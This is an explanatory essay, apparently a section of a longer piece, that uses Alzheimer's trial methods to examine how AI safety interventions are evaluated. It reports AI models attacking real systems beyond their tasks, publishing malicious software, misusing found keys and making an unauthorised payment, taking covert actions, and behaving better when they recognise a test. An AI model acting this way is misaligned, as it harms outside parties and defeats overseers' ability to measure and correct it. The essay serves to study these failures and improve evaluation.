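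OpenAI researchers ran a more direct test in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. They used automated grading to measure how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they graded real conversations with the new model the same way and compared the rates. They did this for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results.

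They also tried to make predictions from an ordinary safety evaluation made up of difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, the simulation correctly predicted the direction 92% of the time. The difficult prompts did so 54% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. The comparison probably rests on only 13 cases, since 12 and 7 correct out of 13 would give these percentages. Even so, it is direct evidence that a standard kind of safety score can improve while the behaviour it is meant to measure becomes more common.

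Difficult prompts can still show whether a determined attacker will succeed, which ordinary conversations seldom reveal. But a developer should not use them to estimate how often ordinary users will run into a problem.

The simulation's predicted rates had a correlation of 0.91 with the real ones. But some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others in every model, so simply repeating the previous model's rates would also give a high correlation. Williams and colleagues compared the two methods for GPT-5.4 and found that the simulation was no better overall. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but for 8 of the 11 cases where the rate had changed by at least 1.5 times, which are the cases a developer most needs to know about.

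The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2. They traced most of the error to differences between the simulated and real systems. They suspect the main difference was that the simulation generated replies through a different process from the live service, a problem they have since fixed. They estimate that if the simulated system had matched the real one, every prediction for GPT-5.4 would have been within a factor of about 2.5 of the actual rate.

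The tools that agents use are harder to simulate, because an agent may take hundreds of actions that depend on files and websites. The researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses, using the original files and past results. A model that compared real and simulated runs could identify the real one only about half the time. The simulations evidently look realistic, but this is weaker evidence than a correct forecast.

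Outsiders can use the method too, but less accurately. Predictions based on public WildChat conversations were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. They were right about which of two models was safer 64% of the time. So an independent evaluator could learn something about a model's likely behaviour without access to private conversations, but not enough to tell which of two similar models is safer.

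Even the best of these results have two limits. The same graders scored the simulated and the real conversations, so if they overlooked a kind of misbehaviour in both, the prediction would still look accurate. The researchers also predicted misbehaviour rather than the harm it causes, which can vary widely, since a false statement about a web search may hurt nobody but a single answer might help someone build a weapon.

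### Testing the benchmark

The best evidence on amyloid came from comparing drugs' effects on amyloid with their clinical effects across many trials, including failed ones. A developer can test a benchmark the same way. It would apply perhaps ten interventions, each to a separate copy of the same model. The interventions would vary in kind and strength and include some that the developer expects to fail. For each copy, it would record the changes in benchmark score and in misbehaviour in simulated conversations. If larger benchmark gains reliably go with larger falls in misbehaviour, the benchmark is a useful surrogate for interventions like those. If a 20-point gain reduces misbehaviour no more than a 10-point gain, working for the extra points is a waste of effort.

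The developer should measure misbehaviour in the model's actions and finished work, because Google's penalty shows how misleading the model's words can be. The developer should also count how often each copy of the model refuses harmless requests, and repeat the comparison for each new type of intervention.

Once an intervention seems safe enough to release, the developer can run a controlled trial by randomly assigning real conversations to the model with or without the intervention. For common problems such as sycophancy, the trial could produce an answer in days. It would also show whether the simulated conversations had predicted the right result.

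It is much harder to check whether benchmark scores predict rare disasters. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including one. Developers can't wait for enough biological attacks to learn whether a benchmark predicts them, so they have to rely on indirect evidence for the worst harms. They can check whether the benchmark predicts the results of expert red-teaming, or whether people with access to the model get further with a harmless version of the dangerous task, though both measures are still surrogates for actual harm.

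## What if the subject can tell it is being tested?

Functional unblinding can bias an Alzheimer's trial, because people who guess they are on the drug may score better out of hope. An AI model that recognises a safety test causes a bigger problem, because it may change the behaviour the test is meant to measure.

### What ARIA gives away

A participant who develops ARIA (brain swelling or bleeding) usually needs extra scans and may have to pause treatment, and either is a strong hint that they are on the antibody. In the main donanemab trial, 36.8% of people on the drug had some form of ARIA, compared with 14.9% on placebo. The two groups were about the same size, so someone who learned they had ARIA had a 71% chance of being on the drug, rather than 50%. For the swelling form alone, the chance was 93%.

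*Avoiding future controversies in the Alzheimer's disease space* recounts a disagreement inside the FDA about whether unblinding had spoiled EMERGE, the more successful of the two aducanumab trials. The statistical review expressed doubt that the trial was adequately controlled, while the clinical review found no systematic evidence of bias. The trial had safeguards against unblinding, and about one in ten people on placebo also had ARIA. But the CDR-SB depends partly on what caregivers report, and a caregiver is likely to know about the extra scans.

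Wolters and Labrecque (2024), in *Potential impact of unblinding on observed treatment effects in Alzheimer's disease trials*, calculated how large the bias would have to be to explain each drug's whole benefit. They assumed that everyone with ARIA worked out that they were on the drug and nobody else did:

bias needed per person = benefit in the trial ÷ (share with ARIA on the drug − share with ARIA on placebo)

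For lecanemab, this is 0.45 ÷ (0.215 − 0.095), or about 3.8 points on the CDR-SB.

| Drug | ARIA on the drug | ARIA on placebo | Benefit (points) | Bias needed (points) | Decline on placebo (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecanemab | 21.5% | 9.5% | 0.45 | 3.8 | 1.66 |
| Donanemab, all participants | 36.8% | 14.9% | 0.70 | 3.2 | 2.42 |
| Aducanumab, high dose, EMERGE | 44% | 8.8% | 0.39 | 1.1 | 1.74 |

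To explain the results for lecanemab and donanemab, the bias would have to be larger than the whole decline on placebo, so people who guessed correctly would have to finish the trial better than they started. That is hard to believe, though a bias large enough to explain the aducanumab result is conceivable.

Besides ARIA, infusion reactions could also have been a clue. They occurred in 26.4% of people on lecanemab, compared with 7.4% on placebo. If nobody had both side effects and everyone with either one guessed they were on the drug, the bias needed would fall to about 1.5 points.

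Nobody has measured how much such a guess improves scores on these scales. Wolters and Labrecque borrowed a figure from depression trials, where the placebo effect is equivalent to 1 or 2 points on the CDR-SB. An effect of that size in patients with the swelling form of ARIA would explain 25 to 50% of lecanemab's benefit. The figure is probably too high for dementia, since people with depression often recover on their own during a trial. But lecanemab's benefit is small enough that even a modest bias matters.

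The trials' investigators repeated their analysis, leaving out each participant's results from the moment ARIA or another event might have unblinded them. The estimated benefits hardly changed. This is somewhat reassuring, but Wolters and Labrecque point out that this analysis can favour the drug. It removes more people from the treated group than the placebo group, and those people may differ from the rest. For example, carriers of the APOE4 gene variant are more likely to get ARIA, so if they also decline faster, leaving them out makes the treated group look better.

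A safer remedy is to keep extra scans from revealing who is on the drug. Whenever someone on the drug needs one, the investigators could invite someone on placebo for one too.

### Behaviour that changes under test

Unblinding can change how hard a patient tries or how generously a caregiver answers, but it does not change how much plaque a scan detects. If a trial's clinical scores are in doubt, researchers can still use the scans to check whether the drug reached its target. Recognizing a test can affect everything a model writes and does, so AI researchers may have no measurement that is unaffected.

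A safety intervention can also make a model better at recognising tests. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test and misbehaves 20% of the time when it doesn't. Training raises the share of tests it recognises from 10% to 90%:

before: 0.9 × 20% = 18%

after: 0.1 × 20% = 2%

Measured misbehaviour falls by almost 90%, yet in real use the model misbehaves as often as before.

Schoen and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for this effect in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Scheming means secretly pursuing goals that the developer does not want. They measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They taught OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models written principles against covert action and trained them to reason about the principles before acting. On 26 kinds of test unlike those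 used in training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

The trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers edited the reasoning to add or remove such remarks, then let the model continue. It took fewer covert actions when the reasoning mentioned a test than when it didn't. Awareness of being tested was therefore a cause of good behaviour, and the researchers could not rule out that it produced part of the improvement.

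If training reduced o3's rate of covert action from 13% to 0.4% only by changing its awareness of being tested, o3 must have recognised the test in at least 97% of the runs where it would otherwise have acted covertly. That seems unlikely, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

### Awareness in the 2026 models

Anthropic now also looks for awareness that the model doesn't put in writing. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity examines transcripts of automated safety audits, and a judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the audited model seemed to treat the situation as a test and that this affected at least one of its choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the results from the system card for Mythos 5.2.

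| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema complains that the card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour. This is a fair criticism. The 43% might consist of cases where the model behaved better than usual, in which case the audit understates the danger, or of cases where it took risks because it thought nothing was real.

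Anthropic could compare misbehaviour in the 43% with misbehaviour in the rest, but this would have the same weakness as leaving out patients with ARIA. The most contrived scenarios are probably the easiest for the model to recognise as tests, and they may also be the most likely to elicit misbehaviour. A fair comparison would run the same scenario with and without the signs of a test.

### Models that called the real internet a simulation

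In 2026 several models attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests, which gave researchers rare evidence of what models do when a supposed test has real consequences. In September, Anthropic described four such incidents in *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents*. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed.

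Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted that the model believed this, saying the models seemed to have mistaken real targets for part of the exercise. After further study, Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion about only 1% of its actions.

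The researchers then replayed the moment before the model committed to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acted outside its assigned environment about 45% of the time, as before. If its belief in a simulation had been driving its behaviour, weakening that belief should have changed the behaviour more. The model stopped using its original route only when it was told outright that the target was a live system on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

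In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company it had correctly identified as real, but it mistakenly treated the attack as permitted.

| Change to the replay | Opus 4.7 continued to access the company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company was real | 67% |
| A notice on the system forbidding access | 23% |
| An instruction from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

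A developer who assumed that both models had simply mistaken reality for a test would have fixed the wrong thing in Opus 4.7.

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did in roughly 30%. The newer models took these actions only after stating that the setting was simulated. They were right, so they might have held back in a real setting. But Mythos 5 had also stated that its setting was simulated when it was acting on the real internet.

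### Telling the model that the target was real

A separate incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute ran its tests with internet access and some safety filters off to find out what the models could do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 exceeded its instructions in ways that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

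Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this run with simulated tools. Models on long tasks periodically summarise their work and continue from the summary. The researchers edited the summary to add up to 16 statements or clues that the project's owner was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack just as often, including in all 25 runs with all 16 edits. Yet after about four edits, when asked separately, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. A test consisting only of questions would therefore have missed that the model continued the attack anyway.

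When the summary included a section telling the model not to attack, the number fell to 3 out of 25. So Mythos 5 mostly obeyed the prohibition, but information about who would be hurt made no difference.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that a flat statement of reality changed what the model did. The results most likely differ because of where the text appeared. Anthropic put its statement in the latest output the model had read, whereas AISI put its edits in a summary of earlier work. In another of Anthropic's experiments, a reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came last in the conversation, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns after it. The incidents also differed in other ways, so this explanation is not certain.

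### Why the newer models attacked less

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models on 100 simulated security exercises, counting how often each tried to deliver an attack on an outsider.

| Model | Attempted an attack | Stated that its tools' results were fake | Main reason given for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% | Harmful or outside the task |
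| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |

The last column gives a reason not to rank the models by attack rate alone. GPT-5.5 never attempted an attack, but it mostly cited obstacles, so it might attack if the task were easier. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for its reasoning in 153 of 200 runs and might have attacked more often if it had been able to continue.

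A model's suspicions can distort these rates in either direction. A model may attack because it thinks its surroundings are fake and expects no harm, in which case the test exaggerates the danger. This may have happened with GPT-6 Astra. The test understates the danger if a model behaves unusually well because it thinks someone is testing its conduct. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of runs. The newer Anthropic models raised it much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently attribute the lower attack rates to better alignment.

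Test awareness probably does not explain the whole drop in attacks. If Opus 5 behaved exactly like Mythos 5 whenever it did not suspect a test, it would need to have suspected one in at least 98% of the runs where it would otherwise have attacked. For Mythos 5.1 the figure is over 99%. In Anthropic's audits, awareness shaped only about a third of these models' transcripts. At that rate it would have lowered attacks from 60% to about 40%, still far above 1%. AISI's exercises may have been much easier to recognise as tests than the audits were, so awareness could explain more of the drop than this estimate suggests. It is also unclear how much of any real improvement would carry over to real use. The same two models took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of Anthropic's simulated runs, so their rates depend heavily on the scenario.

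Bad behaviour in a test is harder to dismiss. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting it as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 said this while attacking real people. Models sometimes mistake ordinary work for a simulation too. OpenAI found reasoning about being in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic. A model that is reckless only when it believes it is in a simulation would still be reckless in some of those cases.

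### Varying the signs of a test

To check whether awareness explains an intervention's effect, a developer should give the same tasks to copies of the model with and without the intervention, and vary how much each task looks like a test. One version might closely imitate real work, another might contain the usual oddities of an evaluation, and a third might announce that it is a test. The developer should assign the versions at random and report misbehaviour for each. With two imaginary interventions, the results might look like this:

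| Version of the task | No intervention | Intervention A | Intervention B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like real work | 20% | 5% | 19% |
| Contains some signs of a test | 15% | 4% | 8% |
| Announces a test | 8% | 2% | 1% |

Intervention A cuts misbehaviour by about three-quarters in every row. Intervention B does almost nothing when the task looks real, but it looks better than A if the developer publishes only the last row.

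The developer also has to check that the versions changed what the model suspected, since it may recognize even the realistic one as a test. Reading the model's reasoning is not enough to establish this. Mythos 5 rarely mentioned an alignment test during AISI's exercises, but when the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it said an alignment test 45% of the time. The question may have prompted some of those answers, so it helps to examine the model's internal activity as well. Training can also stop a model from writing that it is being tested without removing its awareness of the test, much as Google's accidental penalty made its model talk less about shortcuts.

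Researchers need to vary the two kinds of suspicion separately. They can tell the model that its tools are simulated without mentioning a test of its conduct, or tell it that its conduct is being tested without saying that the tools are simulated. If misbehaviour rises in the first case and falls in the second, averaging the results would hide two large effects.

Developers can also copy the idea of giving extra scans to people on placebo. They could add typical signs of a test, such as invented company names or oddly convenient files, to some of the model's harmless everyday tasks. Those signs would then be weaker evidence to the model that it was being tested.

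## Do early results justify the next step?

After each phase of testing, a drug company decides whether to pay for the next. The step to Phase 3 is the most expensive, and companies usually take it based on small trials. In the decade that Cummings and colleagues studied, Phase 2 trials of Alzheimer's drugs averaged 142 patients, and Phase 3 trials averaged 833.

### Picking the best of several small trials

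Suppose five companies each test a useless drug on 142 people, half of them on placebo. Individual changes on the CDR-SB have a standard deviation of about 2.3 points over 18 months, so the difference between the two groups will typically be off by chance by:

2.3 × √(2 ÷ 71) ≈ 0.39 points

Statisticians call this the standard error. Some of the five drugs will look harmful and others helpful. The best of five results is on average 1.16 standard errors above the truth, so the luckiest drug will seem to prevent 0.45 points of decline. Lecanemab showed the same benefit in Phase 3, but that trial had about 1,800 participants, so luck is a much less plausible explanation.

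| Number of useless drugs tested | Apparent benefit of the best, 142 people per trial | Apparent benefit of the best, 833 people per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.22 points | 0.09 points |
| 5 | 0.45 points | 0.19 points |
| 10 | 0.59 points | 0.25 points |
| 20 | 0.72 points | 0.30 points |

Picking the best result also exaggerates the benefit of drugs that work. If untreated patients lose 2 points and each of the five drugs prevents 0.2 points of that loss (10%), the best-looking one will seem to prevent about 0.65 points (32%). A company that believed this figure would plan a Phase 3 trial of about 400 people, for the usual 80% chance of detecting a benefit that large. It would need more than 4,000 people for the same chance of detecting the real benefit. A trial of 833 people would detect it about one time in four.

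*The Evolution of Randomized Clinical Trial Designs to Assess Therapeutics in Alzheimer Disease*, a 2026 conference abstract covering 203 trials, reports that the average Phase 2 trial grew from 42 people in 1992 to 237 in 2024. If five useless drugs were each tested in a trial of 42 people, the best would seem, by chance, to prevent 0.83 points of decline. In trials of 237 people, it would still seem to prevent 0.35 points.

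Useless drugs can advance past Phase 2 without anyone cheating. The register that Cummings and colleagues searched listed 206 Phase 2 trials. If every drug in them had been useless, about five trials would still have shown a statistically significant benefit by chance, and companies would have taken those drugs further.

### Dimebon

Dimebon, an antihistamine once sold in Russia, had one of the most impressive early results of any Alzheimer's drug. In 2008 Rachelle Doody and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* on a trial of 183 people at 11 Russian sites. After 26 weeks, people on dimebon scored 4.0 points better than those on placebo on a 70-point cognitive test (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 5.7). Pfizer then paid the drug's developer, Medivation, $225 million for a share of the rights.

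The two companies ran a Phase 3 trial, CONNECTION, with 598 people in several countries. In 2010 they announced that dimebon had helped neither cognition nor overall functioning. A second Phase 3 trial, in about 1,000 people already taking the Alzheimer's drug donepezil, failed in 2012.

Picking the best of many trials is a poor explanation for dimebon's early result. The Russian result was about 4.5 standard errors above zero, which a useless drug would achieve about three times in a million. Even among 206 trials, that would be very unlikely. Something must have differed between the Russian trial and the later ones, but nobody has established what. It may have been the patients, the way staff scored the tests, or how well the blinding held.

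A confidence interval accounts only for chance, so this one would have been just as narrow if the staff at those 11 sites had unknowingly scored treated patients too generously. A second small trial, with different staff in a different country, could have revealed such a bias for much less than the cost of Phase 3.

### The AR1001 subgroup

In November 2026 AriBio presented Phase 3 results for AR1001, a daily pill that relaxes blood vessels and is meant to increase blood flow to the brain. pharmaphorum's *Mixed results for experimental Alzheimer's therapies at CTAD* (2026) reports that the trial, POLARIS-AD, had 1,535 patients and lasted 52 weeks. Patients on the drug did slightly better overall than those on placebo, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among patients taking no other Alzheimer's drug, however, those on AR1001 declined 31% more slowly.

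The comparison within this subgroup is probably fair, because investigators assigned its members to the drug or placebo at random too. But a company can divide 1,535 people in many ways, such as by age, sex, genes, stage of disease or other medicines. If it looks at ten independent subgroups, a useless drug has a 22% chance of showing a significant benefit in at least one. Even if AriBio chose this subgroup in advance, it designed the trial to measure the drug's effect across all participants.

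AriBio would also have to show that the drug works better without other medicines than with them. That requires comparing the two effects directly, because a significant result in only one group does not establish that the effects differ. If the groups are the same size, the margin of error on that comparison is twice the margin on the overall result.

A biological explanation would add little support for the result, because researchers could have found one for the opposite result. If AR1001 had seemed to work only alongside other drugs, AriBio could have said that the treatments reinforce each other.

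Two earlier companies also ran new trials in the kind of patients who had seemed to benefit, and both trials failed. R-flurbiprofen seemed to help patients with mild Alzheimer's in Phase 2 but didn't work in them in Phase 3. Eli Lilly's third large trial of solanezumab, which followed up an apparent benefit in patients with mild disease, also missed its main goal.

POLARIS-AD also had an encouraging result on the MMSE, one of several secondary measures, but the difference only just reached significance and is weak evidence for the same reason. AriBio plans to ask the FDA whether the data could lead to approval. It would be better to use the 31% figure to plan another trial, enrolling only people who take no other Alzheimer's drug. Biogen does plan a new trial of diranersen, but it chose the dose that looked best of three after the earlier trial missed its main goal, so the benefit is likely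 to shrink.

### Did institutions keep failed approaches alive?

Guth argues that drug companies carried weak evidence forward for institutional reasons. He reviewed 567 trials and looks closely at 12 very large ones. Eleven of the 12 targeted amyloid, and he counts ten that ended for futility or lack of efficacy. He says all 12 began after journals had published another explanation of the disease, such as inflammation or infection.

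Guth blames regulatory precedent, entrenched reviewers and sunk costs. Once the FDA had accepted amyloid removal as grounds for accelerated approval, amyloid offered companies a known route to the market. People who had built their careers on amyloid filled grant panels, editorial boards and companies' advisory boards. An executive who ends a billion-dollar programme after Phase 2 faces angry investors at once, whereas one who continues and fails can blame the biology.

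The dates do not support the argument from precedent. The FDA first accepted amyloid removal as a basis for approving a drug in June 2021, with aducanumab, and all 12 trials had begun by the end of 2020. Companies may have hoped for such a decision, but they had no precedent to follow when they started these trials.

The dates also weaken Guth's main example of sunk costs. He writes that the third BACE inhibitor entered Phase 3 after the first two had failed, and the fourth after the third. But by his own account, the large trials of lanabecestat began in September 2014 and July 2016, and the trial of elenbecestat in October 2016. Merck did not stop its first Phase 3 trial of verubecestat until February 2017. The companies arguably erred in ignoring a published warning about the enzyme's other functions, but no BACE inhibitor had failed in Phase 3 when these trials began.

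Guth's choice of trials also makes the record look worse. His table lists the largest *terminated* trials, so it leaves out the main trials of lecanemab and donanemab. Each of those had more than 1,700 people, and both found slower decline. Three of the 12 trials he lists were extensions, which mostly continued treatment for people from earlier trials and were hardly separate attempts to target amyloid.

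The evidence for entrenchment is mostly testimony. George Perry, who edits the *Journal of Alzheimer's Disease* and has long doubted the amyloid hypothesis, says grant reviewers marked down his trainees for their association with him. The journalist Charles Piller has collected similar complaints about what critics call the "amyloid mafia". These accounts may well be accurate, and such reviewers could have prevented the early research that other ideas needed. But companies paid for the 12 large trials, so public grant panels had only an indirect influence on them.

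Guth's point about published alternatives is weaker than he thinks, because their existence does not show that the chosen target was wrong. When nobody knows the cause of a disease, journals will contain several competing explanations, and a trial of any one of them will begin after the others have appeared. A company that had tested an antibiotic in 2016, for example, would have been ignoring published work on amyloid, inflammation and insulin.

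Many of the alternatives have also failed. The largest of the 12 trials, with 3,494 people, tested the diabetes drug pioglitazone. Simufilam, which targets a protein called filamin A, missed both main goals in a trial of 1,125 people. Johnson & Johnson stopped its trial of the tau antibody posdinemab in November 2025, and GSK and Alector stopped a trial of nivisnebart, a drug meant to raise levels of the protein progranulin, in April 2026. Semaglutide and AL002 also failed.

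Guth acknowledges these failures and calls them his most important findings. He concludes that trials treat people too late, mix patients with different diseases, and use measures that cannot detect slow benefits. If he is right, loyalty to amyloid explains less of the trials' failure, because companies that switched targets in 2014 would have had the same problems.

Guth reports that Dennis Selkoe answers the critics by saying scientists settled on amyloid because the evidence for it was strong. Guth proposes to settle the dispute by looking at what researchers did next. He argues that they would have changed course as the failures accumulated if they had been following the evidence, and that they did not.

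This test cannot distinguish between the two accounts. Someone with good reasons to suspect amyloid, who knew the early drugs had barely removed any, could reasonably have kept trying. Two of the later antibodies slowed decline slightly. But Selkoe exaggerates when he cites consistently slower decline in trials of anti-amyloid drugs, because people on BACE inhibitors or solanezumab did no better than people on placebo.

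His reply also justifies the choice of target better than the choice of individual drugs. The genetic evidence was a good reason to test some drug against amyloid, but it didn't justify giving solanezumab a third large trial after two had failed. Sunk costs may have influenced decisions like that one, but a public register contains only the trials, and finding out would take records of the meetings where executives chose to continue.

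### Who decides that an AI model is safe enough?

An AI developer has similar reasons to continue. By the time it tests its safety interventions, it may have spent months training the model and promised it to customers, and competitors may be about to release theirs. The developer usually decides for itself whether the evidence is good enough.

Developers can change the limits they set for themselves in published safety policies. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists updates to two of its policy's thresholds since the previous report, one for AI that automates AI research and one for help with biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the third version of the policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario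 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the changes as necessary for flexibility. He may be right that rules written before anyone has seen a model will sometimes be wrong, and drug companies also amend their trial plans. But the more easily a developer can change a stopping rule, the less outsiders can learn from its decision to continue.

Outside reviewers can supply some of the missing scepticism. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) presented the view of METR, an evaluation group, on Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate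 for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

METR's agreement is weak evidence that any safety intervention works. If participants in a drug trial stay well because they never had the disease, their health is not evidence that the drug works. METR's agreement will also become less reassuring as models become more capable, whereas a safeguard that had been shown to work might keep some of its value.

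Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The internal version included examples that Anthropic left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

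METR had reached a similar verdict in May about an earlier report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion, but it agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

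In both cases the reviewers thought the company was probably right but its evidence was inadequate. A drug regulator would normally refuse approval in that situation and ask for a better trial. METR has no such power, and its reviews appeared after Anthropic had begun using the models.

More access has helped only partly. In November, METR published two further assessments, for which Anthropic had shared extensive private data. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave METR's main conclusions but not most of the evidence behind them. Anthropic had redacted the majority of what METR found most informative,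 saying that this material could help other developers move faster. METR noted that much of this evidence could be read in several ways, which would make a second outside opinion especially useful.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not independent enough to be a real check. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges adds that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic in public is some evidence against the concern about social ties, but the objection about revocable authority is harder to answer. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank cannot withdraw its supervisor's powers, because they come from the law.

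### What alignment papers leave out

Developers and their reviewers also rely on published research, where failures are easy to miss. Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University is measuring how often AI alignment papers follow practices that make results easier to check. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study of ten papers.

| Practice | Papers that followed it | 95% confidence interval |
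|---|---|---|
| Discussed limitations or remaining risk | 9 of 10 | 60–98% |
| Reported worst-case or adversarial tests | 4 of 10 | 17–69% |
| Disclosed enough for others to examine the work | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| Reported results completely | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| Cited independent verification of the main claim | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |

Navaie scored only ten papers and did so alone, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have agreed. A larger study, with at least 30 papers and two readers for each, is under way. The four papers with worst-case tests were about red-teaming and robustness, where such tests are the subject. The other six, on training from human feedback or on models' internal workings, had none.

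Navaie treats the score of zero for independent verification as the strongest finding, but the method partly explains it. Other teams usually repeat an experiment after it is published, so a paper can seldom cite its own replication. Researchers could still have asked an outside group to attack or audit their results before publishing, but none of the ten papers reported doing so. The low score for complete reporting is more worrying for anyone choosing a safety intervention. If researchers publish only the method that worked, readers cannot tell how much of its success came from picking the best of several.

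Nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations, though Navaie admits this was an easy test to pass. In a separate audit of eight influential papers, almost none gave a structured account of what remained uncertain.

### Fixing the rules in advance

Before testing a safety intervention, a developer should write down the main outcome, the size of the test, and the results that would count as success or make it stop. It should also record how many versions it tries. Suppose it tests 20 versions of a filter, each on a different set of 400 requests, and none of them works. If the model misbehaves on 10% of requests without a filter, the luckiest version will seem to cut this to about 7%. The developer can then test that version on 10,000 new requests, where the apparent improvement will almost certainly disappear.

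Adding more requests will not correct a biased test, and a biased test may have been the problem with dimebon. Another team should repeat the test with its own requests and its own grading method.

The stopping rule needs to state who can overrule it and on what grounds. Biogen followed its rule when it stopped the aducanumab trials, then revived the drug after further analysis. An AI developer that revives an intervention this way should treat the new analysis as a reason for another test and keep the intervention out of its safety case until it has the results. If it changes the main outcome or the threshold, it should publish the old version next to the new one, with the date and reason for the change.

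Outsiders also need to see the versions that failed. Some of these records would help attackers or competitors. For those, Navaie suggests that the developer list what it is withholding, explain why, describe how a qualified outsider can get access, and state when it will reconsider. An evaluator who can see all 20 filters can work out how much luck contributed to the best one's result, even if the public never learns how any of them works.

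## How to plan a staged test of a safety intervention

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that does office and programming work. In 1% of its tasks, the agent finds a password or key and uses it without permission. The developer has designed extra safety training that it expects to cut this rate to 0.5%. This example, including the results below, is invented, but the behaviour is realistic. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in June 2026, during testing, an OpenAI model made an unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it had found.

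The developer makes two copies of the model, gives only one of them the training, and writes down a plan before testing either.

| Stage | Question | Test | Stop if | Claim that a pass allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation test | Does the training change the behaviour at all? | 200 tasks per copy with a key in plain sight, plus 200 harmless tasks | The treated copy is not significantly better, or it refuses more than 4 harmless tasks | The training reduces misuse when temptation is strong |
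| Screening run | Is the rate on ordinary tasks below 1%? | 1,950 ordinary tasks on the treated copy | It misuses a key 13 times or more | This copy misuses keys in fewer than 1% of such tasks |
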